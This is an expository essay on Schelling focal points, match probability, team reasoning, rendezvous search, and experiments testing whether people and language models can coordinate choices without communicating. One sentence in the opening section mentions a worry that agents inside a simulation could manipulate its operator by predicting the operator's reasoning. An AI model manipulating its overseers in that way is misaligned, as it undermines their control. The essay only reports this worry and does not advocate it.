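# Can minds without shared history predict each other's canonical choices?

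## What two strangers must match, and what they share anyway

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people trying to match each other pick because it stands out to all of them. The idea comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who described a puzzle about it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). Two people must meet in New York City on a known day. They have not agreed on a place or an hour and cannot communicate, but each knows that the other has the same problem. Schelling put the puzzle to an informal sample of people, probably most of them in or near New Haven, Connecticut. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon.

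The same problem arises between minds that have no city, language or species in common. A radio astronomer who hopes to hear from another civilisation has to guess which frequency its engineers would use. Some philosophers argue that agents too far apart to ever communicate could still cooperate, which requires them to settle on the same terms. Others worry that agents inside a simulation could manipulate its operator by guessing how the operator reasons. All of these cases depend on how often two such minds would make the same choice.

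In 2006 the ABC television programme *Primetime* tried the New York puzzle with real players. The producers put six pairs of people in different parts of Manhattan with $100 and no clues, and asked them to find the other pairs, who were strangers to them (ABC News, *Mission Impossible*, 2006). All six pairs started thinking about landmarks and stations, including the Empire State Building, Grand Central, Penn Station and Times Square. According to Massive Science's *To find extraterrestrials, we have to think like extraterrestrials*, within hours they had converged on Times Square and the observation deck of the Empire State Building, and every pair had independently picked noon.

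Jason Wright, an astronomer who works on SETI (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), attributes the players' success to their "shared cultural heritage" (*Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, 2020). They all knew the same buildings, partly from the same films, and that noon is a special time of day. We can be sure of sharing very little with another species. The players also had an advantage over Schelling's respondents because they could try one landmark after another.

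Even within one country, the obvious answer can change in a few decades. In an interview with Aaron Steelman, *Thomas Schelling* (2005), Schelling explained why Grand Central had been a popular answer to his question about where to meet in New York. In the 1950s, most students in New England attended single-sex colleges, so couples often met in New York, where their trains came in at Grand Central. When Schelling asked later students the same question, they almost never chose Grand Central.

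The puzzle grew out of a drive across the United States that Schelling took with two college friends. They briefly lost one of the party in San Antonio, Texas, and each spent the afternoon thinking, without discussing it, about where to go if they were separated again in another city. Each wanted a place that every city has exactly one of, that any police officer could point out, and that public transport reaches. That left the town hall, the main police station and the main post office. All three chose the post office, because before leaving home they had each given their mothers a list of cities where they would collect mail.

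Strangers could have worked out those criteria too, since they follow from the problem. The tiebreak came from the friends' shared history. Without it, three people choosing at random among three buildings would all pick the same one only one time in nine.

### Focal points, salience and canonical choices

Game theorists call a problem like this a pure coordination game, in which the players gain only if their choices match and do not care which match they reach. Schelling drew it as a grid where one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both win if they land on the diagonal. Every cell on the diagonal is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by switching alone. But these cells all have the same payoff, so the players cannot use payoffs to choose among them.

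People manage anyway, because the options have names, positions and associations. Schelling thought a rational player should use these labels if they help both players win. In his view, standard game theory, which treated the labels as irrelevant, was wrong about rational play as well as psychology.

Salience is the quality of standing out, whatever its source. The philosopher David Lewis, who took up Schelling's idea in 1969, tied salience to uniqueness. One of Schelling's tests shows why uniqueness matters. People had to choose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads. Eleven chose the house and met there, but the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

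*An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination* (Abitbol, 2009) describes three kinds of salience that the economists Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden distinguished in 1994. An option has primary salience if it comes to mind. It has secondary salience if a player picks it believing that it will come to other people's minds. It has Schelling salience if it follows from a rule that would lead both players to the same choice if both used it. Schelling's example is the instruction to name a positive number. People who are just picking tend to say 3, 7, 13, 100 or 1. Among people trying to match each other, the most common answer is 1, which two-fifths of Schelling's sample gave. People have too many different favourite numbers for any of them to be a safe bet, but the rule "choose the smallest positive number" leads both players to 1.

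Strangers can't easily use secondary salience, which depends on knowing what tends to catch the other's attention. Culture probably matters here, though it is hard to say how much. When Abitbol put versions of Schelling's questions to 199 people from 45 countries, agreement was mostly weaker than in Schelling's sample but still well above chance. Two parties who know nothing about each other have to rely mainly on rules.

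A canonical choice is the one a reasoner would treat as natural or default among many equally good options. Most people start counting at 1, while many programmers start at 0, and each group finds its own starting point natural. A single mind can therefore have a canonical choice on its own, but a focal point requires at least two minds that expect the same thing of each other.

### Match probability and bits

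Match probability is the chance that two parties choosing separately pick the same option. Suppose one party picks option i with probability p(i) and the other picks it with probability q(i). The chance that both pick i is p(i) × q(i), and adding this up over all the options gives

match probability = Σ p(i) q(i).

If two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 100 uniformly at random, they match 1 time in 100, because each of the hundred numbers contributes 1/100 × 1/100. If instead both put half their weight on the number 1 and spread the other half evenly over the other 99, they both say 1 a quarter of the time. Matches on the other numbers add about a quarter of a percentage point, bringing the match probability to 25.3%.

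This works only if they favour the same number. A strong sense of which number is natural makes a match less likely when the other player favours a different one. If one player puts half the weight on 1 and the other puts half on 100, the match probability drops to about 0.76%, which is worse than if both had chosen at random.

Players who know each other's leanings can do much better. If one player says 1 half the time, another who knows this should always say 1, which gives a 50% chance of matching. If both reason this way, they match every time. Even a mild shared preference can therefore guarantee a match, provided that each player knows about it and expects the other to act on it.

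Bits are often a convenient unit for these chances. The number of bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability, so each bit stands for one fair coin flip that has to come out right. A 1 in 1,024 chance is 10 bits. Matching on a number from 1 to 100 takes 6.6 bits if both players choose uniformly, 2.0 bits if they lean towards the same number, as above, and 7.0 bits if they lean towards different ones.

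Bits are useful here because they add. Suppose two parties have to agree on a frequency, a code and a coordinate system, and have a 1 in 8 chance of matching on each. Each choice counts for 3 bits, so the total is 9 bits, and the chance of matching on all three is 1 in 512. This assumes that the choices are independent, which they may not be, since two parties who agree on the first convention may think alike and so be more likely to agree on the next. Still, the example shows how quickly a plan can become hopeless when many arbitrary choices have to match, even if no single match looks very hard.

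### Matching, searching and predicting

People often use "guessing what the other would choose" for three tasks that differ a lot in difficulty.

One task is to match simultaneously. Each party commits to an option without seeing the other's choice, and they succeed only if they choose the same one. This is Schelling's game, and the formula above applies to it directly. Distant agents who want to cooperate without any contact must also match this way.

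Another is searching, where a sender picks one encoding for a signal and the receiver tries one reading after another until something makes sense. The receiver's chance of success is the total probability of all the readings it tries, so trying many can make up for a poor guess. Wright gives the example of Breakthrough Listen, a radio search that examines billions of narrow channels at the same time. Without such a search, a receiver would need 30 bits of information to pick the right channel out of a billion, and the equipment in effect replaces that information with computing.

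A search succeeds only if the right reading is on the list and the receiver recognises it. The sender can make recognition easier by transmitting a beacon, a signal meant to be found by someone the sender does not know. In *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature*, Wright, Sheikh and colleagues (2018) consider the category useful because game theory applies to searches for beacons. A long list also brings false alarms, since every extra channel is another chance for noise to look like a message. Breakthrough Listen therefore typically ignores signals weaker than 25 times the noise level. Wright estimates that a search of just two or three well-chosen frequencies could pick up signals several times fainter, so good guesses still help a receiver who can scan everything.

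The remaining task is predicting someone who is not trying to be predicted. Schelling illustrates the difference with a game in which one person names a card from a deck and another has to guess it. If the first person wants the guess to succeed, both will look for a card that stands out. If the first person wants it to fail, drawing a card at random limits any guesser to a 1 in 52 chance, or 5.7 bits of uncertainty. In between are people who do not care either way and just follow their habits. Predicting them requires knowing those habits, and the rule that leads two cooperating players to the number 1 is not much help with someone who happens to like 7. An agent guessing how a distant predictor reasons faces this kind of problem, and the predictor may have good reason to be hard to guess.

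Evidence about one of these tasks therefore does not automatically apply to the others. If a receiver decodes a message after trying a thousand readings, that success shows the message was decodable, but not that the receiver would have chosen the same code independently.

Covering several options at once can make all three tasks easier. If one player picks a single number from 1 to 100 and the other may name ten, the chance of a match rises from 1% to 10%. If both may name ten, their lists share at least one number about 67% of the time, even when they choose at random. Wright therefore suggests that a sensible transmitter would use many frequencies. But a transmitter with limited power has less power for each frequency, and some decisions allow only one choice, such as how two parties divide a sum of money.

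Feedback helps too. Players who find out after each attempt whether they matched need to succeed only once, because they can then repeat that choice. Two players choosing at random from 100 options will need 100 attempts on average to match. They could do it in about 50 if one stuck to a single option while the other went through the whole list, but they would have to agree on who does which. Schelling mentions an everyday example of this problem, in which a telephone call is cut off, both people ring back, and both get a busy signal. Feedback between stars is very slow, since a reply from 100 light-years away arrives two centuries after the original message was sent. Parties who can never exchange a signal get no feedback, so their success depends entirely on how they choose the first time.

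### What strangers might share

Physics is an obvious candidate for what two strangers share. In 1900 Max Planck proposed units of measurement built from constants of nature, and argued that they would keep their meaning for extraterrestrial and non-human cultures. Schelling's book mentions a natural radio frequency of hydrogen as a possible meeting point between civilisations. But physics allows more than one convention. Wright lists several ways to construct "natural" units that seem about equally natural and give different frequencies.

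Mathematics looks even safer, since 1 is the smallest positive whole number for anyone who has the concept. But two strangers who agree on mathematical truths may still use different notation. Wright points out that physicists could write much of their mathematics more compactly if they used 2π instead of π as the basic constant.

Strangers in the same part of the galaxy also see some of the same sky. In 1987 astronomers saw a star explode just outside the Milky Way. Other civilisations could have seen it too, and the astrophysicist Guillermo Lemarchand suggested in 1994 that they might have used it as a cue to start transmitting. The explosion would give them a common reference time, although its light reaches different stars in different years.

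Evolution may have pushed unrelated minds in similar directions. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued that we could converse with aliens if they were motivated to cooperate, because every problem-solver has to cope with limited space, time and materials. He called his own arguments "very weak". Similar pressures could produce similar ways of thinking without producing the same arbitrary conventions.

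Finally, the parties share the problem. Each is looking for an option that the other could also find, which rules out many choices, as it did for Schelling and the two friends in the car. This helps only if the other side is also trying to coordinate, which Massive Science describes as the central assumption behind using Schelling points in SETI.

All five are conjectures, and Wright doubts that we can easily tell which parts of our physics are universal and which are accidents of its history or of the way humans think. Each can be tested, at least indirectly, against the signals and codes people have designed for unknown recipients, results in the theory of computation, and what separately trained AI systems learn. The most direct tests have actual players play Schelling's kind of game. The players now include AI systems as well as people, as in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*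 (2026).

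## How people and language models settle on the same choice

Schelling's respondents matched each other's choices far more often than chance would predict, but their answers alone do not show how. Economists have proposed two main explanations. Players may predict their partner's choice and match it, or look for a rule that would lead them both to the same option. Strangers would have to rely mainly on such rules.

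### Level-k reasoning and team reasoning

The best-known theory based on prediction is level-k reasoning. It starts with an imaginary level-0 player, who picks whatever comes to mind. A level-1 player assumes the partner is at level 0 and gives the answer most likely to match. A level-2 player responds in the same way to a level-1 partner, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, but each player assumes the partner could be at any lower level.

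Suppose that people asked to name a positive number, with no reason to match anyone, most often say 7. A level-1 player who knows this will say 7 to match them. A level-2 player expects the level-1 player to say 7, so says 7 too, and the same holds at every higher level. Level-k reasoning can make a popular answer more popular, but it can't replace 7 with 1 as long as the players are right about each other's habits. Yet 1 was the most common answer among Schelling's respondents when they tried to match. A level-k theorist would have to say that the respondents misjudged what other people pick offhand.

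Team reasoning, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed, explains the switch more easily. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what you will do?" In a pure coordination game, the individual question has no firm answer because each player's best choice depends on the other's, but the team question sometimes has one. For Schelling's number question, each player works out that both should name the smallest number, and then names it.

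The two theories can be hard to tell apart. Suppose two players get $10 each if both choose A, $1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Nearly everyone would choose A. A team reasoner chooses it because "both choose A" is the best rule for the pair. A simpler explanation is that a player with no idea what the partner will do treats the partner's choice as a coin flip, which makes A worth $5 on average and B worth 50 cents. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, designed games in which the two explanations predict different choices. Their results were inconsistent with the coin-flip explanation.

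Team reasoning is also incomplete, because it doesn't determine which rule to use. "Choose the smallest" and "choose the roundest" would each work if both players followed it, so the players must think of the same rules and rank them the same way. This may be easy for two people who learned arithmetic at similar schools, but less clearly so for minds with no such background in common.

### Picking, guessing and coordinating

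Experimenters can test whether people do more than repeat their habits by comparing those who are trying to match with those who are not. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) gave participants the same open-ended questions but asked only some of them to try to match a partner's answers. Those trying to match agreed more often.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues adapted this design for 301 people in the United States. Each person answered 12 questions, such as naming a city, a colour, a disease or a positive number. One group only had to give valid answers. Members of a second group could win a $1 bonus for matching a randomly chosen partner, and members of a third could win it for differing from their partner. Pairs agreed 14% of the time when they were just picking, 31% when they were trying to match and 4% when they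 were trying to differ. The surprisal of a match was therefore 2.8 bits when people were just picking and 1.7 bits when they were trying to match.

The usual measure in these experiments is the coordination index, the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. If n people take part and m(j) of them choose option j, then

coordination index = Σ m(j) × (m(j) − 1) / (n × (n − 1)).

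This is the probability that two randomly chosen members of the same group pick the same option. The formula subtracts ones because nobody can be their own partner. If 30 out of 50 people choose one option and the rest spread evenly over four others, the index is 0.39. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers often multiply the index by the number of options. This normalised index is about 1 when people choose at random and, on a five-option question, 5 when everyone agrees. In the example it is 1.94, so people match nearly twice as often as they would by chance.

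In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) added a third instruction to test level-k reasoning against team reasoning. They gave around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham short lists of options. Some had to pick an option, some to guess what another participant would choose, and some to coordinate with a partner. If people coordinate by predicting each other, the coordinators should choose much the same options as the guessers. Team reasoners could instead settle on an option that few people would pick or guess, as long as a good rule leads to it.

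*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* reports different results for the two cities. In Amsterdam, the normalised averages were 1.12 for picking, 1.27 for guessing and 1.85 for coordinating. In Nottingham, they were 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18. The Amsterdam guessers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, so guesses of this kind would not by themselves explain the coordinators' success. In Nottingham, the guessers already agreed about twice as often as chance, and trying to coordinate added little. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that one of their experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. That fits these averages, which suggest team reasoning in Amsterdam and cognitive hierarchy theory in Nottingham.

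Each city had its own list of 14 questions, so this result doesn't show a difference between Dutch and English people. Some questions have an obvious popular answer, while others have an option that stands out for a more abstract reason. People may use whichever method suits the question.

Several of the Nottingham questions had a popular answer. When the options were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, people who were guessing or coordinating overwhelmingly chose Saturday night. Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People could have chosen Ontario because it is the only one that isn't an American state, but most chose Florida. The normalised index was 2.88, so about 58% of pairs matched, compared with 24% when people were just picking. Being the odd one out is therefore not enough to make an option focal,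 even for people who are looking for a focal point.

Florida is a poor choice for a stranger, who would have to know about beaches, theme parks and what people in Nottingham think of them. Abitbol's international test, in which agreement weakened but did not vanish, also suggests that only some focal points depend on culture. But people from different countries still have a great deal in common, including a human body and usually some schooling. Researchers can vary what two language models have in common much more precisely than they can with two people.

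### Language models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and most current chatbots are built on one. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* tested more than 20 models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. The main comparison covered seven models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss families. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

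When nobody had asked them to coordinate, models from the same family agreed with each other far more than people did. On the Nottingham questions, the normalised index for picking was 2.21 within the Llama family and 1.99 within the Qwen family, against 1.20 for people. When the task was to coordinate, the gap mostly closed. In Amsterdam, Llama models scored 2.24 and Qwen models 1.92, against 1.85 for people. In Nottingham, the scores were 2.50 and 2.14, against 2.18. But when the researchers pooled the answers of all seven models, people clearly did better in Nottingham.

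The gaps between people and models were largest on three questions. On the list of times, people settled on Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. On the list of places, the models tended to choose whichever option came first, which was an unreliable way to match because the experimenters had shuffled the list and the two players could see different orders. The third question offered champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy as a prize. People trying to coordinate chose money so consistently that about 87% of pairs matched. The models most often chose chocolate and matched about 54% of the time.

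The researchers then gave the models hints. One prompt told a model that it was from Nottingham, that its partner was a person from Nottingham, and that it should choose what people there would like. The models now chose Saturday night in nearly all cases, and their index on that question rose to 4.74 out of 5. On average across the questions, models given this hint did as well as people or better.

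This makes the original failure look less like a lack of ability. The basic prompt specified only that the models were playing with another language model, whereas the human participants knew they were in Nottingham. Part of the hint was information about the partner, which a level-k reasoner needs and a stranger wouldn't have.

Another prompt recommended choosing the option most different from the others. On the list of places, the models then converged on Ontario and scored 2.86, nearly the same as the 2.88 people had reached with Florida, but a person and a model playing together would seldom have matched. With the prizes, the models similarly settled on winning nothing, the only option that isn't a prize. The coordination index measures only how much the members of a group agree with each other, so a high score doesn't show whether an outsider would agree with them.

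Models also based choices on features that most people would miss. One Nottingham question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People who were guessing mostly chose 2000, the round number at the start of a new millennium. Many of the models chose 1979 because it is the only prime on the list. Choosing the only prime is a good rule, and a mathematically minded alien might well prefer it, but choosing the roundest number is also a good rule, though it depends on counting in tens.

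The researchers tested the GPT-oss models at different reasoning levels and found that longer reasoning did not reliably improve the results and sometimes made them worse. The larger model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then chose the first option on the list anyway. With the hint about Nottingham and a high reasoning level, it often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year. It also chose red from a list of colours because red is the club's colour.

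A likely reason is that more thinking turns up more candidate rules, which gives two players more chances to choose differently. Consistent with this, Ballestero and colleagues found that when they told models to think thoroughly before picking an answer, copies of the same model agreed 45% of the time instead of 57%. For two strangers, being very intelligent may not make up for having different ideas about which rule is the natural one.

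### Copies of one model and models from different makers

Ballestero and colleagues also put their 12 open-ended questions to 16 language models, asking each model every question 50 times under each set of instructions. They could then compare pairs of copies of the same model with pairs of different models and pairs of people.

| Players | Just picking | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
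| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Models from competing companies matched each other much more often than people living in the same country did. The companies train their models on largely the same kinds of text, and often in similar ways, whereas every person has had a different life.

These differences grow quickly when several choices have to match. Suppose a plan requires ten independent choices, each with the average chance of a match. Two copies of a model would match on all ten about 4% of the time, two different models about once in 700 attempts, and two people about once in 120,000.

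Different models often agreed even when they had no reason to match. They made the same choice 36% of the time when asked only to pick, or 26% when the prompt also told them to think first, compared with 52% when they were trying to match. Shared habits could therefore account for between half and 70% of their success at matching. The pairs that agreed most when picking also tended to agree most when trying to match.

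Some models had such strong habits that the task hardly affected how often their copies agreed. Copies of Gemma 3 27B, a small model from Google, agreed 92% of the time when picking, 92% when trying to match and 93% when trying to differ. Agreement between copies of Claude 4 Sonnet, made by Anthropic, fell from 89% when picking to 79% when trying to match. Most of the other models agreed more often when they tried to match, and a few improved greatly, including one version of DeepSeek that went from 37% to 74%.

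Agreement between copies of a model is especially weak evidence that strangers can predict each other's choices. Two copies of a program that involves no randomness will always give the same answer to the same question, without any reasoning about each other. Language models usually involve some randomness, which users can raise or lower with a setting called temperature. Copies agreed more often on all three tasks at the lowest temperatures, and they agreed less often at the highest.

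The models also chose some answers strategically. When they were just picking a positive number, 1 was only the fourth most common choice, at 5.8% of answers. When they were trying to match, it made up 78.8%. The letter E, the most common in written English, rose from the fifth most common choice to half of all answers. Level-k reasoning again has trouble explaining these switches, because a player who correctly predicted the other models' habits would have no reason to switch to an answer that few of them pick.

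The models' written reasoning supports this. Ballestero and colleagues had another language model classify it, and found that models trying to match mostly discussed what would stand out to the partner, or which option was uniquely suitable for both. The share of texts with this kind of strategic reasoning rose by 68 percentage points when models were coordinating rather than just picking. Agreement between copies rose by only 14 points, so a model can describe the right strategy without matching its partner much more often.

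Telling the models who their partner was made little difference. Agreement on the matching task rose by 1.7 percentage points when they were told that the partner was an identical copy, and did not change significantly when they were told it was a person. The models processed this information, since it appeared in their written reasoning, but they gave nearly the same answers regardless of the partner. This works well when the partner tends to choose the same answers, but could work badly otherwise.

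The researchers also made the models less alike, without changing their training, by giving them short personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants. The models' behaviour moved closer to people's, and different models became worse at matching each other.

An informal forum test gives a similar picture with stronger models. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 each answered 75 short prompts, scoring a point for every other model that gave the same answer. The average score was about 1.7 out of 4, so a typical pair matched on about 43% of the prompts. Answers had to match in spelling, which probably lowered the scores a little. The models did well on concrete prompts, such as a capital in Europe (Paris), and worse on open-ended ones. Although they came from four American companies and one Chinese company, they also converged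 on "Springfield", a focal point that puzzled the test's Norwegian author. A reader explained that it is a very common name for American towns and the setting of *The Simpsons*.

### When people and models play together

A person and a language model have less in common than two language models or two people from Nottingham, so they are a somewhat better stand-in for minds without shared history. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B and calculated the normalised index for the mixture. On the coordination task, adding the model lowered the index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and by 0.87 in Nottingham. About half of the pairs in such a mixture consist of two people or two copies of the model, so the mixed pairs presumably did worse than these figures suggest.

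With the prompt to choose the most distinctive option, adding the model's answers no longer reduced agreement in Amsterdam. In Nottingham, the same prompt made agreement worse, and the index fell by 1.04. This would fit if people in Amsterdam had used abstract rules and people in Nottingham had relied on popular answers, since an outsider who looks for the odd one out can match the first group's answers but not the second's. The evidence is suggestive at best because the samples were small, with 50 answers from each source.

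People and models did better in a game called the Bargaining Table. Two players each have a position on a 9 × 9 board with several discs of different values scattered across it. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on who gets a disc, that player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. With five discs, the players can agree on any of 32 divisions, and each player would prefer some of these to others.

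The researchers had GPT-oss-120B play against choices that university students had made in an earlier experiment. Pairs of students had earned about 51 points combined over the set of games, while a student and the model earned about 61. A simple program that gave every disc to the nearest player earned 66 or 76 with the students, depending on which side it played. Two programs that each claimed everything lost about 42 points combined.

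The board probably explains much of this success. Both players can see the distances, and the rule "each disc goes to whoever is closer" settles nearly every case without any knowledge of culture. Players must accept the rule even when it gives the other side more, so the game tests willingness to compromise as well as salience. Still, a model that often failed to match people on holidays and prizes matched them well when the problem itself contained a usable rule.

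Someone who isn't trying to match is harder to predict. In another test, a model used a terrain map of a hiker's last known position to predict where searchers had found the hiker. Even the best prompt to consider trails, streams, landmarks and human behaviour improved the predictions by an average of only 11 metres across 65 real cases. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up somewhere salient, the same prompt reduced the average error from 2,580 metres to 2,410. GPT-5.5 made that judgement from a map that showed the true location, so nobody could have known beforehand which cases would benefit.

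### Why strangers would probably do worse

All of these players had learned from other people. The models learned from human writing, which includes many lists of cities, jokes about Springfield and quite possibly discussions of Schelling's puzzles. A model that picks 1 when it needs to match another player may have reasoned from the fact that 1 is the smallest positive whole number, or it may have learned from that writing that people pick 1 in such games. The experiments can't easily distinguish these explanations.

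The 52% match rate between different models is therefore best treated as a rough upper bound for strangers on questions of this kind. A mind that never encountered human culture would have no reason to say Paris, and might not have the concept of a city. The bound is less reliable for questions with a good abstract rule, because two strangers who both reason carefully about numbers could conceivably match more often than the models did if they settled on the same rule.

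In every test, the experimenters also gave both players the same question, in a language they understood, and the same names for the options. Two players can agree on "heads" because each knows which side of the coin the other means by it. Strangers who have never been in contact may have no common names for their options, and would have to tell the options apart some other way.

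## What can be chosen when the options have no shared names

Two players sit in separate rooms, each with ten levers. Every lever is wired to one in the other room, and the players win if they pull a connected pair. The levers look alike, and each player has numbered their own without seeing the other's numbers. Schelling's respondents did well by choosing 1, the smallest number, but that doesn't help here because one player's lever 1 may be wired to the other's lever 7.

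This game has relabelling symmetry, which means that someone could swap the options around without changing anything both players can describe. The symmetry puts a firm limit on the first attempt. Suppose there are n levers, one player pulls the lever they call i with probability p(i), and the other pulls the lever they call j with probability q(j). Because the numberings are unrelated, any two such levers have a 1/n chance of being connected, so

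match probability = Σ p(i) × q(j) × 1/n = 1/n,

where the sum runs over every pair of i and j. The products p(i) × q(j) add up to 1, so the players' habits make no difference. Two people who both love the number 7 do no better than two who pick at random, and two people with different favourites do no worse. With ten levers, a match costs 3.3 bits.

Haller and Crawford (1990) built this limit into game theory in *Learning How to Cooperate*. According to *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996), the model allows only "attainable" strategies. A player must treat two options alike if nothing distinguishes them, and players in indistinguishable positions must follow the same strategy.

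### Learning from failed attempts

Players who can try again and see what happened last time can use that result to coordinate. With three levers, they match on the first attempt a third of the time. If they fail, they have pulled two different levers, leaving one that neither has pulled. Both players can identify that lever without a shared name, so they can be certain of matching on the second attempt by choosing it.

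Matching is harder with two levers than with three, because a mismatch leaves no untouched lever. The players can only keep choosing at random until they match, which takes two attempts on average, but they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of still not matching after ten. With four levers, a mismatch leaves two that someone has pulled and two that nobody has. The players then have a 1 in 2 chance of matching next time if they both choose from the same pair, whichever pair that is.

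Language models can also learn from earlier rounds. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds with five identical levers. Each copy saw the levers under its own scrambled numbering. Choosing at random throughout would produce two matches on average, and choosing at random until the first match and then staying with that lever would produce 6.4. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 7.2 matches, and copies of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.1.

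The task is harder if players learn only that they failed, not what the other player did. The mathematician Steve Alpern proposed such a problem in 1976 and developed it in a 1995 paper on what he called rendezvous search. *Ten Open Problems in Rendezvous Search* (Alpern 2013) gives the example of two friends who have agreed to meet for lunch at the Mozart Café in Vienna. When they arrive, each learns that there are four cafés with that name. They can each try one café a day until they meet.

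If the friends had agreed on roles, one could wait while the other went round the cafés. Two identical searchers following the same fixed plan cannot take different roles. If both wait, they may wait forever, and if both walk the same way round a circular path at the same speed, they always stay the same distance apart. Identical searchers therefore have to randomise so that they eventually do different things.

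In *The rendezvous problem on discrete locations*, Anderson and Weber (1990) proposed that players who don't meet on the first day each toss a biased coin to decide whether to stay put for the next n − 1 days or visit the other n − 1 places in random order, repeating this until they meet. According to *Codes, Lower Bounds, and Phase Transitions in the Symmetric Rendezvous Problem* (Dani, Hayes and colleagues, 2016), the best bias brings the average meeting time down to about 0.83n days. With 100 cafés, that is 83 days, compared with 100 if the friends chose at random every day and 50 if they had fixed roles. Sharing one bit of information, which of them should wait, would therefore save them about a month.

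The Anderson–Weber strategy is the best possible for two or three places, but *The Anderson-Weber strategy is not optimal for symmetric rendezvous search on K4* (2009) shows that this is not true for four. Alpern still listed the four-place case as unsolved in 2013. The problem is hard because the players cannot use any rule that relies on outside facts, such as "the older person waits". Weber compares the solution to an entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which would have to suit "all life forms".

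A landmark may narrow the choice without settling it. In another of Alpern's examples, two astronauts land at random on a small, smooth sphere and try to find each other. If the sphere spins, its two poles stand out from all other points. But the astronauts still have to choose between the poles, and Alpern suspects that they would do best to move back and forth between them at random.

### Features that only some players notice

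Real options are rarely identical, but a difference helps only if both players notice it. Michael Bacharach, one of the economists behind team reasoning, made this the basis of variable frame theory. A player's frame is the set of attributes they are thinking about, such as colour or shape. *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory* (Bacharach and Stahl, 1997) gives the example of a row of bottles in which one has the shape used for hock, a German white wine, and the rest have the shape used for claret. Players who notice shape can choose the hock bottle, pick a claret bottle at random, or pick any bottle at random. Players who don't notice shape can only pick a bottle at random, and can't consider whether their partner is thinking about shape.

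Suppose there are ten objects, one of which is odd, and each player independently has a chance v of noticing the oddity. Players who notice it choose the odd object, and the rest pick at random. For someone who has noticed, the partner has a chance v of having noticed too, in which case they match. Otherwise the partner picks the odd object one time in ten. This gives

match probability for a player who has noticed = v + (1 − v)/10 = 0.1 + 0.9v.

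Picking at random would give 0.1, so choosing the odd object is better whenever v is above zero. If the partner hasn't noticed anything, choosing it is no worse than picking at random.

The oddity raises the pair's chance of a match only when both notice it, which happens with probability v². Before either has looked, their chance of matching is therefore 0.1 + 0.9v².

| Chance v of noticing | Match probability for a player who has noticed | Match probability for the pair |
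|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10% |
| 10% | 19% | 11% |
| 50% | 55% | 33% |
| 90% | 91% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A feature that each player has an even chance of noticing saves only about 1.7 of the 3.3 bits that a match would otherwise require. This matters for strangers because their senses may differ. For example, a red object among green ones doesn't help a pair match if one of them can't see colour.

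Players may also have to weigh how rare a feature is against how likely the partner is to notice it. Suppose three of the ten objects are red, which everyone notices, and two others have a faint scratch. Players who both choose a red object match a third of the time. If everyone who notices the scratch chooses a scratched object, a player who has noticed it matches with probability v/2, where v is now the chance that the partner noticed it too. Choosing a scratched object is better only if v is above two-thirds. *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (Bacharach and Bernasconi, 1997) reports an experiment in which people did make this kind of trade-off.

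An option can have a description that fits nothing else and still not be focal. In another version of the bottle example, every bottle has a different colour, and one is still hock-shaped. "The blue bottle" picks out one bottle, but so do "the green bottle" and "the yellow bottle", and nothing favours one colour over another. Only the hock-shaped bottle stands out by its shape, so Bacharach and Stahl's theory selects it. They call this principle "symmetry disqualification", and acknowledge that it had no serious experimental support in hard cases. People don't always follow it. The players in Nottingham chose Florida even though Ontario was the odd one out.

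### Why the worse lever can be the better choice

Players can also tell options apart by their payoffs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with two players and ten levers, nine of them identical. If both players pull the same lever, each gets 1 point for any of the nine, but only 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

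Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. The strangers should pull the tenth, because it is the only one of its kind, so both can find it and earn 0.9 for certain. Nothing both players can describe distinguishes the other nine, so players who aim for one of those match one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average. The tenth lever would therefore still be the right choice if it paid only 0.12.

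Bacharach and Stahl analysed the same structure in 1997, before machine-learning research made this game well known. Their version had one hock bottle that paid less than the claret bottles. They found that, with K bottles and a payoff of 1 for matching on a claret bottle, fully rational players should choose the hock bottle if it pays more than 1/(K − 1). For ten bottles the threshold is one-ninth, the same as with the levers.

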